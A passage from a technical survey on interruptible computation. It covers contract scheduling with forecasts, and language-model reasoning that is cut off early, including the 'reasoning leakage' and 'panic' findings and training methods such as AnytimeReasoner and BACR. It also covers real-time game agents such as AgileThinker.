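The agent may be able to get a reliable answer to a simple question about the interruption even if nobody can predict exactly when it will come. Suppose the agent can choose between the plain doubling schedule and one whose runs are all 1.41 times as long. The first finishes runs at 63 and 127 seconds, and the second at 89 and 180. The first has the longer completed run if the interruption comes between 63 and 89 seconds, and the second does if it comes between 89 and 127. The agent can therefore choose between them with one yes-or-no answer about which kind of interval the interruption will fall in. At 126 seconds, choosing the second schedule gives a completed run of 45 seconds instead of 32.

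With *n* correct answers, the agent can choose among 2^*n* such schedules and guarantee a ratio of 2^(1 + 1/2^*n*), while the worst case stays at 4. The guaranteed ratio is 2.83 for one answer, 2.38 for two and 2.18 for three. Angelopoulos and Kamali proved that no method can do better with the same number of answers.

This method works like a binary search, so a single wrong answer can make the agent choose a bad schedule. The paper's more cautious method uses only *n* schedules and picks one that leaves room for error. If at most a fraction *p* of the answers are wrong, it guarantees a ratio of 2^(1 + 1/*n* + 2*p*). With ten answers, at most one of them wrong, the guaranteed ratio is 2.46. The less cautious method would reach 2.00 with ten correct answers, but one wrong answer could raise the ratio back to 4.

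### A predicted distribution or several predicted times

A distribution is useful even to an agent that doesn't fully trust it. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, keep the worst-case ratio at 4 and use the predicted distribution only to improve the average. They show that every schedule with that ratio is a doubling schedule, if we imagine it as starting with infinitely many tiny runs. The agent therefore only has to choose one factor by which to scale all the runs.

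Their guarantee follows from an averaging argument. At any interruption time *t*, the longest completed run of a doubling schedule is between a quarter and a half of *t*. We can write its length as (*t*/2) × 2^(−*u*), where *u* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the scaling. Averaging over all scalings gives

(*t*/2) ∫₀¹ 2^(−*u*) d*u* = *t*/(4 ln 2).

This holds for every *t*, so it also holds on average for any distribution of interruption times. At least one scaling must do at least as well as the average, so the agent can always find a schedule for which the mean interruption time is at most 4 ln 2 (about 2.77) times the mean length of the longest completed run.

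In practice the agent can try a few evenly spaced scalings and keep the best. Four scalings guarantee a ratio of at most 3.03, and the result is often lower. Angelopoulos and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.51 with four scalings when interruption times were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5% of the mean.

They also argue that distributions are less fragile than single predictions, but their proof covers only one family of distributions, in which the interruption falls between some time *D* and 2*D* and earlier times are more likely. If the true distribution differs slightly from the predicted one, the ratio rises only slightly. This family is a special case, because every scaling gives the same ratio, 2.77, so the agent loses little by choosing the wrong one. A distribution concentrated almost entirely at 126 seconds is nearly the same as a single prediction and is just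 as fragile.

The forecast may also be a list of possible times without probabilities, as when several experts disagree. For any *k* predicted times, some doubling schedule has a ratio of at most 2^(2 − 1/*k*) at every one of them. This bound is 2 for one time, 2.83 for two, 3.17 for three and 3.73 for ten, so each additional predicted time weakens the guarantee.

The ratio also depends on how the predicted times are spaced. If the experts predict 63 and 126 seconds, one schedule can finish a run at both times, and the ratio is about 2 at each. If they predict 89 and 126 seconds, the agent can't avoid a ratio of about 2.83 at one of them. If they predict 120 and 126 seconds, the agent should finish a run at 120, which gives a ratio of about 2.1 at 126. Finishing a run at 126 instead would give a ratio of about 3.8 at 120.

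### Choosing among schedules with the same guarantee

All the rescaled doubling schedules have the same worst-case ratio, so the agent needs another criterion to choose between them. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) proposes three. Two of them use the gap between the schedule's ratio and 2, the best possible ratio for an agent that knows the interruption time but must keep the worst case at 4. The agent can minimise either the largest gap or the average gap over a range of interruption times. The user weights each time, normally giving the most weight to times near the forecast.

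The third method, *conditional value-at-risk*, maximises the average length of the longest completed run across a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. Including all cases maximises the overall average, while including only the worst case gives the fully buffered schedule, which finishes a run at the start of the predicted range.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested these methods with a predicted range of 20% on either side of the forecast and a bell-shaped weighting with a standard deviation of 5%. The average ratio was 2.96 for the schedule aimed exactly at the forecast, 2.50 for the fully buffered one and 2.27 for the one that minimised the average gap. They describe the interruption times as uniformly distributed over the range, but if they were, no doubling schedule could average below 2.50. The figures fit interruption times that follow the bell-shaped weighting instead.

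On that reading, the best schedule finishes its long run about two standard deviations before the forecast. For a forecast of 126 seconds, the target is about 114 seconds. A full buffer would move the target to 101 seconds, which protects against interruptions that hardly ever happen but shortens the run in all other cases.

Greater caution had only a small drawback in the same test. Focusing on the worst tenth of outcomes, rather than the worst nine tenths, shortened the average completed run by about 3%.

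### Committing before the interruption

Some agents get no credit for an answer they have not yet committed to. A buyer may lose an auction while still comparing reports on the item, even if she already has a good idea of what to bid. Peter Frazier and Angela Yu studied this problem in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines* (2007). Their agent gathers evidence to choose between two hypotheses and incurs a penalty if a random deadline arrives before it decides. They showed that, for a large class of deadline distributions, the agent should require less evidence to decide as time passes.

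Suppose an agent makes one observation per second, and each observation points to the correct hypothesis 70% of the time. The interruption is equally likely at any moment in the next 40 seconds. The agent scores 1 for a correct decision and 0 if it is wrong or still undecided. Working backward from the fortieth second gives this rule, where the lead is the number of observations for one hypothesis minus the number for the other.

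| Time elapsed | Lead needed to commit | Chance of being right with that lead |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 s | 3 | 93% |
| 9 to 27 s | 2 | 84% |
| 28 to 36 s | 1 | 70% |
| 37 s or more | 0 | 50% |

The required lead falls because waiting becomes riskier. At the start, the chance of an interruption in the next second is 1 in 40, but after 37 seconds without one, it is 1 in 3. If this chance stayed constant, as it does when interruption times are exponentially distributed, the required lead would too.

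This rule gives a correct decision 78% of the time. However, an agent that always waits for a lead of three does almost as well, so the falling threshold adds little in this example.

A provisional answer helps much more. If the agent reports whichever hypothesis is ahead when it is interrupted, it never has to commit early and can use every observation. It is then right 92% of the time, with the same evidence and interruptions. Before tuning the threshold, a designer should therefore check whether the agent could make a provisional choice and change it later. The buyer, for instance, could place an early bid and revise it. If the first choice is irreversible, as with surgery, this isn't possible and the threshold matters.

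### When the forecast cannot be trusted

An agent can still use a doubtful forecast to rescale a doubling schedule. Even if the forecast is worthless, the rescaled schedule still doubles and has the same worst-case ratio of 4. The agent should not use such a forecast to justify a larger growth factor or to skip the early runs, because both weaken its protection.

The accuracy of past forecasts can help the system choose the buffer. If interruptions have rarely come more than 10% earlier than predicted, a 10% buffer is reasonable. If they have often come more than a third earlier or later, no buffer can guarantee a better ratio. In that case, asking a simpler question, such as whether the dispatcher will call in the first minute, may get a more dependable answer than asking for the exact time.

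A forecast may also come from someone who wants the agent to fail. They could predict 126 seconds and interrupt at 125. An agent that had committed all its time to one run would have no result, while one with a rescaled doubling schedule would still have the result of a 31.7-second run.

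## Cutting off a language model in the middle of its reasoning

A reasoning model writes one token at a time, so whoever runs it can stop it at any point. It still isn't an interruptible algorithm, because stopping it leaves only an unfinished reasoning trace, perhaps thousands of tokens of trial calculations. Nobody can act on that trace until the model turns it into an answer.

Training usually gives the model little practice at answering from an unfinished trace. Developers let it write a complete trace and an answer, check the answer, and reinforce the whole text if the answer was right. Qi and colleagues note that a trace that exceeds the length limit normally counts as a failure. The model therefore learns to answer after finished traces and gets no extra reward for having a usable answer halfway through. This directly raises only the right-hand end of the performance profile, where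 the trace is complete.

A model stopped early can fail to give the right answer because its reasoning trace hasn't reached that answer yet, or because the trace has reached it but the model doesn't write it down. Better reasoning would help only with the first problem and better answer-writing only with the second, but an accuracy score doesn't show which one occurred.

### How to stop a model

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, stopped models at fixed points and recorded what came out. They first let the model finish, which gives a trace of *T* tokens. Then they go back, keep only the first *XT* tokens, insert a short text *i*, and let the model continue from there. They measure

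*A*ᵢ(*X*) = P(*a*′ = *a*\* | *X*, *i*),

the probability that the new answer *a*′ matches the correct answer *a*\*, and they count the tokens that the model writes after the cut. The cuts come at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the trace.

A hard stop inserts the marker that ends the thinking part of the output, and the model then writes its answer in any form. A stricter version also inserts the opening of the answer, which is the box for the final result on a mathematics problem or the start of a code block on a programming problem. A request to hurry leaves the trace open and inserts a remark, in the model's own voice, that the user wants an answer as soon as possible. The model's instructions include a warning that a user may interrupt but give no time, so these are interruptions rather than deadlines.

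The main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which anyone can download and run. The problems come from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics), the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks). GPT-OSS takes more than six minutes on average on a LiveCodeBench problem, long enough for a user to lose patience.

Cutting at a percentage of the trace makes models comparable, but impatient users interrupt after a certain amount of time, however long the full trace would be. Suppose an easy problem takes 1,000 tokens and a hard one 20,000. A 30% cut falls at 300 tokens on the easy problem and 6,000 on the hard one. A user who interrupts after 3,000 tokens finds the easy problem solved and the hard one 15% done. A curve of accuracy against percentage is therefore not a performance profile in the ordinary sense, since its horizontal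 axis isn't time. Wu and colleagues also cut traces at fixed token counts and report consistent trends.

### Hard stops and reasoning leakage

At first sight, the models behave much like anytime algorithms, in that their answers improve the later the hard stop comes, with a few exceptions. On some programming tasks, a late stop gave slightly better results than no stop at all. According to the project page for UC Berkeley's *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, accuracy doesn't fall much even when the stop comes halfway through the trace.

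Much of this robustness is only apparent, because the models often go on reasoning inside the answer after the marker that should end their thinking. Wu and colleagues call this *reasoning leakage*. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, an early hard stop could make the answer up to ten times as long as after a full trace.

In an invented example, the full trace has 10,000 tokens and the answer has 500. Stopping the model at 30% of the trace should reduce the total to 3,000 + 500 = 3,500 tokens, a saving of two thirds. If the answer grows to 5,000 tokens, the total is 8,000 and the saving falls to about a quarter. The user, who asked for an immediate answer, then waits for 5,000 tokens after the stop, compared with 3,000 before it.

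Leakage also distorts a common type of graph that plots accuracy against the number of thinking tokens. Such a graph would put this case at 3,000 tokens, although the model used 8,000. Wu and colleagues criticize published graphs for Qwen3 and for NVIDIA's models for this reason. A developer who used such a graph to choose a thinking budget would underestimate the cost and the delay.

The stricter stop is a fairer test on mathematics problems because it makes the model fill in an answer box, which leaves less room to reason first. The model's answers are shorter under this stop, and UC Berkeley reports that its accuracy drops sharply. The lower accuracy is closer to a measure of what an interrupted agent has worked out when it is stopped.

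On programming tasks the stricter stop has little effect, because the models reason in the program's comments. In one published example, the program should find every road whose removal would lengthen the shortest route between two towns. Partway through the code, the model writes long comments about which test to apply, including several remarks about being stuck. The test it finally uses is one equation and a rearrangement of the same equation. This test finds roads on *some* shortest route, but the task requires roads on *every* shortest route, so the user waits through the extra reasoning and still doesn't get a solution.

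Some leakage comes after the answer. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, was asked how old Caroline is if Chris is 4, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Caroline is three times older than Ben. Forced to answer early, it put 12 in the box. It then explained its reasoning, calculated 4 × 2 × 3, and put 24 in a second box. This counts as a success only if the examiner reads the second box. An agent that must act at once would fail, because it would act on the 12.

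Terse reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reason with Chain of Draft, a method that keeps each step to a brief note. After a hard stop at 30% of its reasoning, the model's answers were still 1.38 times their normal length on AIME and 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench.

A limit on the length of the answer would expose leakage more reliably than a fixed format. For a mathematics problem, the 128 tokens that Qi and colleagues allowed would leave room for a number and a line or two of working. A limit is harder to choose for a program, because even a solution with no leaked reasoning may need several hundred tokens.

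### Asking the model to hurry

Asking a model to hurry is gentler than cutting it off. On easy problems, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS wrote less when asked to hurry and stayed about as accurate as with full reasoning, while Magistral's output hardly changed in length. But when the request came 90% of the way through the reasoning, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they discussed the request.

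On AIME and LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 sometimes stopped reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this *panic* and link it to accuracy drops of up to 30%. They count a run as panic if the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context, which is fewer than 300 tokens when 30,000 are left.

One example concerns a lottery. Jen picks four numbers from one to ten, and the organisers draw four. She wins a prize if at least two match and the grand prize if all four do. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize given that she won something, write it as *m*/*n* in lowest terms, and give *m* + *n*. GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize. Only one of them wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115 and the answer is 116. The model was checking the 115 by a different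 method when the request arrived, and it then gave a wrong answer. Its trace already had everything the answer needed except one addition, so a lack of time to think doesn't explain the error.

Panic's share of the damage is less clear than the headline figures imply. In the June 2026 version, Wu and colleagues say in one place that panic accounts for over 90% of the new errors at the 30% cut, and in another that it accounts for up to 80% of the lost performance. These shares measure different things, and neither is the frequency of panic, which varies a good deal. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-8B panicked in 3.8% of its AIME runs at the 30% cut, so panic can have lowered its accuracy there by at most 3.8 percentage points. With Chain of Draft, a method meant to save time, it panicked in 13.1% of runs.

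The wording of the request may also contribute to the problem. The inserted remark is a promise to deliver the solution "without delay", so a model that closes its trace immediately is doing exactly what was promised. The request allows the model some time to finish but doesn't specify how much, and neither does any other message in the study. An agent with ten seconds left should write down what it has, while one with a minute left should probably finish its check. Stating the time remaining would turn the interruption into a short deadline, which is an easier problem, though these models might not use the information well.

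### New information is a different test

The most quoted number from the study is a drop in accuracy of up to 60%. It comes from experiments in which the user changes the problem while the model is reasoning and then lets it continue with no time limit.

Wu and colleagues altered the original problems, for example by changing a number, and inserted the correction partway through the trace. In a programming task about a band contest, the correction was that the jury's scores start at 1, not 0. Models often doubted the correction and continued with the old version, especially when the correction came late. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates to this "self-doubt", based on GPT-5's classification of the failures. They a added a sentence in the model's own voice confirming that the update came from the user, which eliminated the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 but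 only reduced it on the harder sets.

A model could pass or fail this test whether or not it has a useful answer to give when stopped, so the 60% does not measure how much is lost by stopping early.

### Training on truncated traces

If the trouble starts with a reward that comes only at the end, the natural remedy is to reward answers along the way. Qi and colleagues do this in AnytimeReasoner, the training method that scores a model at several cut-offs. Let *x* be a question, *z* the trace that the model writes for it, and *b*₁ < … < *b*ₘ the thinking budgets at which a stop may come, with probabilities *P*₁ to *P*ₘ. Write *z*≤*b* for the first *b* tokens of the trace, or all of it if it is shorter. The training maximises

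*J* = E[ ∑ⱼ *Pⱼ* *r*(*x*, *z*≤*bⱼ*) ],

where *r* is the expected score of the answers that the model writes from the truncated trace. To get such an answer, the program adds an ellipsis, closes the trace and inserts a heading that announces the final answer. The model never learns in advance which budget will apply, so the result is meant to be an interruptible algorithm and not a contract algorithm. Qi and colleagues have overloaded servers in mind, which could cut some requests short when too many arrive.

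Scoring every cut also shows which part of the trace led to the right answer. Suppose a trace reaches the right answer between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and keeps it. With four equally likely budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, its scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Each stretch of the trace gets credit for the weighted scores still to come, minus a prediction based on the scores so far. In the table, this prediction gives each score half the weight of the next.

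| Stretch of the trace | Weighted scores to come | Predicted from earlier cuts | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,001 to 4,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 4,001 to 6,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 6,001 to 8,000 tokens | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Nearly all the credit goes to the stretch where the model found the answer. A reward given only at the end would credit all 8,000 tokens equally, including the last 4,000, which added nothing. The full method combines this prediction with the average result of other traces for the same question. That average has the most weight near the beginning, where there are few or no earlier scores.

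Qi and colleagues train thinking and answer-writing separately, although the same model does both. They can weight the budgets however they like when training the thinking. To train the answer-writing, they always weight the four cuts equally, sample several answers from the same truncated trace, and reinforce those that do better than the group. Without this separation, putting most of the weight on long budgets would give the model hardly any practice at answering from short traces.

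They also argue that training for early stops need not conflict with accuracy at full length. A perfect answer-writer could always ignore the later part of a trace, so a longer trace could never lower its expected score. The average score over budgets would then be a lower bound on the score at the full budget, and raising the average would raise that bound. Real models don't meet this condition, and one sign of this is the programming tasks on which a late stop beat no stop. The argument is therefore encouraging but not a guarantee.

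The main training run used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and made one pass through 40,315 mathematics problems. It took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors. For each problem, the model wrote eight traces of up to 8,000 tokens, and four answers at each of the four cuts in each trace. The resulting 128 answers total at most about 16,000 tokens, compared with up to 64,000 for the traces.

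The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, first with the full budget of 8,000 tokens and then averaged over 32 budgets spaced 250 tokens apart. The last column divides the second figure by the first to show what share of full-budget accuracy remains, on average, when the model is stopped at a random point.

| Training | Full budget | Average over 32 budgets | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
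| None (starting model) | 45.6% | 39.8% | 87% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% | 85% |
| AnytimeReasoner, thinking rewarded at full budget only | 52.7% | 44.9% | 85% |
| AnytimeReasoner, longer budgets weighted more | 52.6% | 45.6% | 87% |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal weights | 52.5% | 46.0% | 88% |

GRPO, the standard method, raised accuracy at every budget but helped most at full length, so the model kept a slightly smaller share of its full-length accuracy when stopped early. Rewarding early answers increased that share, but accuracy at full length was 0.2 points lower than with GRPO. These differences are small, and another training run might change them. The gains also varied by benchmark. Average accuracy over budgets rose from 19.0% with GRPO to 22.9% with equal weights on AIME 2024, but only from 26.6% to 27.5% on Minerva.

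Practice in answering from truncated traces explains part of the equal-weights version's gain over GRPO, but not all of it. That version beats GRPO by 3.0 points on average, and the version that rewards thinking only at the full budget achieves 1.9 of those points. The full-budget version also practised writing answers from traces cut at all four cutoff points, so truncation could still have contributed to its gain. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues added only this practice to GRPO and saw a clear improvement, especially in the average over budgets. Their way of assigning credit also helped on AIME without the extra practice.

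### Changing the budgets during training

In place of Qi and colleagues' fixed budget probabilities, *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* uses a schedule that depends on how well the model is doing. It sorts problems into four groups by difficulty and tracks the share *ρ* that the model solves in each. The average budget for a group is

*μ* = *μ*₀(1 − 0.6*ρ*) + 0.3(1 − *ρ*)*b*ₘₐₓ,

where *μ*₀ is the initial average and *b*ₘₐₓ is the largest budget, 4,096 tokens. If *μ*₀ is 1,500, a group that the model solves 90% of the time gets about 810 tokens, and one that it solves 10% of the time gets about 2,500. The schedule also picks problems in proportion to *ρ*(1 − *ρ*), so the model practises most on those it solves about half the time.

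The paper compares the whole method, Budget-Adaptive Curriculum Reasoning (BACR), with its own re-runs of GRPO and AnytimeReasoner. All three start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are the accuracies on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems.

| Thinking budget | GRPO | AnytimeReasoner | BACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 44.2% | 48.6% | 52.7% |
| 1,024 tokens | 53.6% | 58.2% | 61.5% |
| 2,048 tokens | 62.4% | 66.3% | 68.9% |
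| 4,096 tokens | 68.7% | 70.1% | 71.8% |

AnytimeReasoner leads GRPO by more than 4 points at the two smallest budgets and by 1.4 at the largest, as one would expect from training for early stops. This result is useful because it comes from a different group using a different model, but the figures need some care. The text describes BACR's 61.5% as surpassing GRPO's 62.4%, although it is lower. On 24 AIME problems with 1,024 tokens, BACR scores twice as high as AnytimeReasoner, but the difference is only two problems, four solved instead of two.

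The schedule contributes little to BACR's advantage, most of which comes from the method's other parts, including telling the model its budget. Adding the schedule raised accuracy at 1,024 tokens by 0.6 to 0.9 points, depending on which other parts were present. That gain is close to the standard error of a single accuracy figure on 5,000 problems, which is about 0.7 points.

BACR tells the model its token budget before it starts reasoning, so the model can plan for 512 tokens or 4,096, much as a contract algorithm would. Training also scores reasoning traces cut off before the budget runs out, which may give the model some protection against an unexpected stop. But BACR's results come from tests where the model knew its budget in advance, so they apply to services that set the limit beforehand and probably overstate how well the method would work when a user may interrupt at any moment.

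### Writing answers before the stop

All these methods prompt the model for an answer after the interruption, when it has no time left to write one. An agent could instead keep a stored answer, as the courier's planner does. Every 2,000 tokens, it would copy the trace, end the reasoning in the copy, have the model write a short answer from it, and save that answer while the original trace continues. The UC Berkeley page calls for this kind of checkpoint in reasoning.

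Answers of 128 tokens each add 6.4% to what the model writes. The server can keep its internal record of the trace in memory, as Qi and colleagues do in training, so it doesn't have to reprocess the trace for every copy. When the user interrupts, the agent immediately returns the saved answer, which is based on reasoning only about 2,000 tokens old. Neither leakage nor panic can spoil the answer at that point, because the model has nothing left to write. A leaky answer would still take longer to prepare, but no one would be waiting for it yet.

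Programs take more tokens to save. If each one takes 1,000 tokens, saving one every 2,000 tokens adds 50% to the number of tokens written. Saving one every 8,000 adds only 12.5% but leaves longer gaps between saves. The agent must also decide whether a new answer should replace the old one. For code, it can run tests and keep the version that passes more of them. Mathematics problems usually have no such check, so the newest answer is a sensible default, though it will sometimes be worse.

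### Which models these results cover

The main findings on leakage and panic come from small open models. Qi and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and BACR's largest had 14 billion. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues extend their tests to two larger open models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. They couldn't test closed models properly because companies' interfaces don't let outsiders cut into the reasoning. Instead, they had GPT-5.4-Mini write its thinking in a marked part of its answer, which they say is not equivalent.

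Making a model larger doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters did about equally well after hard stops, except on AIME, where the larger ones did better, and they showed no notable trend with size when asked to hurry. These models are all from one family, and the leading models of 2026 differ from it in training as well as size, so the 30% drop shouldn't be read as an estimate for them. Their developers control the reasoning traces and could test them by cutting the traces off in the same way. Customers can only set a limit beforehand or cancel the request, and neither shows what the model would have answered if stopped.

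## Acting in a world that changes while the agent thinks

Unlike a mathematics problem, a busy road changes while a model thinks about it. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a study of language models in real-time games, gives the example of Mario, who keeps running toward an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. If the model takes too long, it misses the chance to jump, even though nothing interrupted its reasoning.

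A *waiting world* changes only when the agent acts, while a *moving world* changes at its own pace. In a moving world, a default action takes effect whenever the agent has no action ready. The courier's default only made her round longer. Mario's default is to keep running, so having no action ready has the same effect as deciding to keep running, and it may kill him.

A late answer may also be out of date. Suppose a snake in a video game has three free squares between its head and a wall, and it moves one square per step. The agent works out a good plan to go forward two squares and then turn left. But the snake moves forward by default while the agent thinks, so if planning takes two steps, the snake has already gone two squares. Following the plan now takes it into the last free square and then into the wall. This plan is worse than turning at random without one, whereas earlier examples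 treated a late answer as less valuable than a prompt one.

### Three games that do not wait

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three such games, together called Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In Freeway, the player crosses a road with several lanes of traffic, and a collision sends the player back to the start. In Snake, the player eats apples that soon disappear and must avoid walls, obstacles and the snake's own body. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a partner who follows an independent script. The default action is to keep moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and to stand still in Overcooked.

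The games measure time in tokens, so the results don't depend on hardware speed. The world advances one step whenever the agent has had time to write a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. On DeepSeek's own service, a token took about 0.047 seconds, so even the fastest setting allows about three minutes per move, far more than a human player would need.

Wen and colleagues compared three main designs:

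- The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chooses a move at every step.
- The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It thinks for as many steps as it needs, then carries out a sequence of moves.
- AgileThinker runs both models at once. R1 keeps planning, while V3 looks at the current state of the game, reads whatever R1 has written so far and chooses the next move.

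The table gives their average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The reactive agent always answers in time, so the pace doesn't affect it, but it does badly when the games get harder. With 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions to 0.15 on the hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

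One game of Snake illustrates all three designs. The reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later. The planning agent had identified the trap but was still reasoning about a position from two steps earlier, so the snake moved by default. In AgileThinker, the fast model used this unfinished reasoning to head for a safer apple.

AgileThinker isn't the best choice at every pace. In Snake, the planning agent beat it by 0.96 to 0.83 when there was plenty of time, and the reactive agent beat it by 0.48 to 0.42 at the fastest setting. AgileThinker runs two models, but it still beat the reactive agent when the two models had to take turns and share the same token budget. With 8,000 tokens per step, it won by 0.72 to 0.32 in Freeway, 0.58 to 0.49 in Snake and 0.85 to 0.37 in Overcooked.

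### Why cutting the reasoning short produced no action

A simpler remedy would be budget forcing, which means stopping R1 at a fixed number of tokens and requiring a move. Wen and colleagues tried this with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and R1 scored 0.01 on average, far below V3's 0.39. R1 mostly produced a useful move only when it finished within the limit. Otherwise, it usually gave no valid move, so the default action took effect.

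R1 behaved much like a fixed computation. In Overcooked it scored 0.66 with a limit of 8,000 tokens and zero with 4,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a built-in setting for its thinking budget, showed a similar drop in Freeway, from 0.93 with 32,000 tokens to 0.76 with 16,000, 0.09 with 8,000 and zero with 4,000. With thinking switched off it scored 0.12, higher than at the two smallest budgets. Gemini also often exceeded its budget.

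The unfinished reasoning was still useful. At 4,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker scored 0.58 using traces from the same R1, compared with 0.39 for V3 alone. So R1 had often worked out something that could improve the next move, and V3 could turn the unfinished trace into a move when the limit came, which R1 couldn't do itself. This resembles saving an answer at intervals while the main reasoning continues, except that a different model writes the answer.

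### Training agents in a moving world

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, blame the training. Language-model agents normally learn in worlds that wait, so they have never had to pay for a delay. Their method uses three techniques:

- The agent trains in games that keep moving, so being late costs it reward.
- Each new state of the game enters the agent's context while it is still reasoning, instead of only after its next move. The agent can then drop a plan that has become dangerous.
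- Training starts at a slow pace and speeds up by stages.

The gradual speed-up starts at 1,600 tokens per step and shortens this interval every 40 training steps, 16 times in all. If the target interval is *d* tokens, each change multiplies the interval by (*d*/1,600)^(1/16). For a target of 50 tokens, this factor is about 0.81, so the interval falls from 1,600 to about 1,290, then 1,040, and so on.

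They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Frogger, where the player crosses a road as in Freeway, and on a version of Snake with fixed boulders. Each game had three training tasks and a fourth that the agent met only in the test, such as crossing the road and returning to the starting square. The table shows how much of its reward each agent lost when the interval shrank from 400 to 50 tokens.

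| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with all three techniques | 18% | 31% |
| Trained with budget forcing | 43% | 54% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| Trained in a waiting world | at least 97% | at least 97% |

With 400 tokens per step, budget forcing was about as good as the new method, so the difference between them comes from the faster settings. AgileThinker's poor result is consistent with the earlier one, because Schneider and colleagues built it from the small model trained in a world that waits while the agent thinks, and their slowest pace is ten times as fast as the fastest Wen and colleagues used.

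An analysis of the new Frogger task separates failures to act from wrong moves. With 50 tokens per step, the agent trained in a waiting world lost every game because a car hit it before it moved. The agent trained with budget forcing always moved in time but lost 76% of its games through a bad move. The agent trained with all three techniques won 69% of its games, lost 19% by being late, and lost 12% through bad moves.

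Budget forcing mostly produced no action with R1, but here it produced wrong ones, probably because Schneider and colleagues trained their model under the limit and forced it to output a move at that point. This prevented missing actions but did not make the reasoning faster. Whether a hasty move is better than none depends on what happens by default. In Overcooked, standing still for one step may do less harm than a mistake, but when a snake is facing a wall, guessing adds little risk.

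They also tested how much each technique contributed on Snake. Each row adds one technique to those above it, and the scores are shares of the maximum reward.

| Training | Training tasks, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting world | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + moving world | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
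| + new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual speed-up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Training in a moving world brought the largest gain at nearly every pace. Showing the agent new states while it reasoned helped mainly at 200 tokens. The gradual speed-up helped most at the faster settings on the training tasks, but on the new task at 50 tokens it added only 0.03. The techniques were added in only one order, so it's unclear from the table what the speed-up would achieve without the other two.

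### Regular steps and unpredictable ones

Both studies used small games with a few possible moves, and harder tests have only begun to appear. *ROAR* (2026) puts agents in a multiplayer shooting game. *VLALagBench* (2026) tests models that control robots, and finds that a delay can reduce performance by making the robot either pause or act on an old observation. Keeping the robot moving during the computation removes the pauses, but with a delay of 200 milliseconds it did not consistently restore the success rate for grasping objects or setting them down.

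A more serious limitation for studying interruption is that the games advance at regular intervals, so the end of each step is closer to a deadline than to an interruption. A planning agent that misses the deadline can also continue reasoning into the next step. *ROAR* also advances at a fixed interval.

AgileThinker relies on this regularity. Its fast model starts only near the end of each step, so that it can read as much of the slow model's reasoning as possible. If a step lasts 8,000 tokens and the fast model needs 2,000, it can start after 6,000 and finish exactly on time. If step lengths were random, with an exponential distribution and the same average, the move would be ready in only 37% of steps. Starting the fast model at the beginning of each step would raise this to 78%. It could then run repeatedly, each time replacing the stored move with one that draws on more of the slow model's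 reasoning. But it would run all the time instead of a quarter of the time, which would slow down the planning on a shared processor.

In the remaining 22% of steps, no new move could be ready, so the agent would have to make sure in advance that the default move is harmless. For example, a snake could turn into open space before a long think, so that a late move doesn't make it hit a wall. The agent could also keep a reserve move from its previous plan, as long as it checks the move against the current state.

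Random intervals would also cause trouble for budget forcing, because Schneider and colleagues set its token limit equal to the interval, and there would no longer be a single interval to match. A low limit would produce hasty moves, and a high one would often leave the agent with no move at all. Their own method sets no limit, but each training schedule ended at the interval used in the test, so the agent could have learned that pace. A natural next experiment, which neither study tried, would be to vary the interval unpredictably during training, much as Qi and colleagues cut reasoning traces at several lengths.

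Some real tasks aren't divided into steps. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, treats observations and actions as continuous streams, so new information may arrive at any time while part of the system is still computing.

### Stopped halfway through an action

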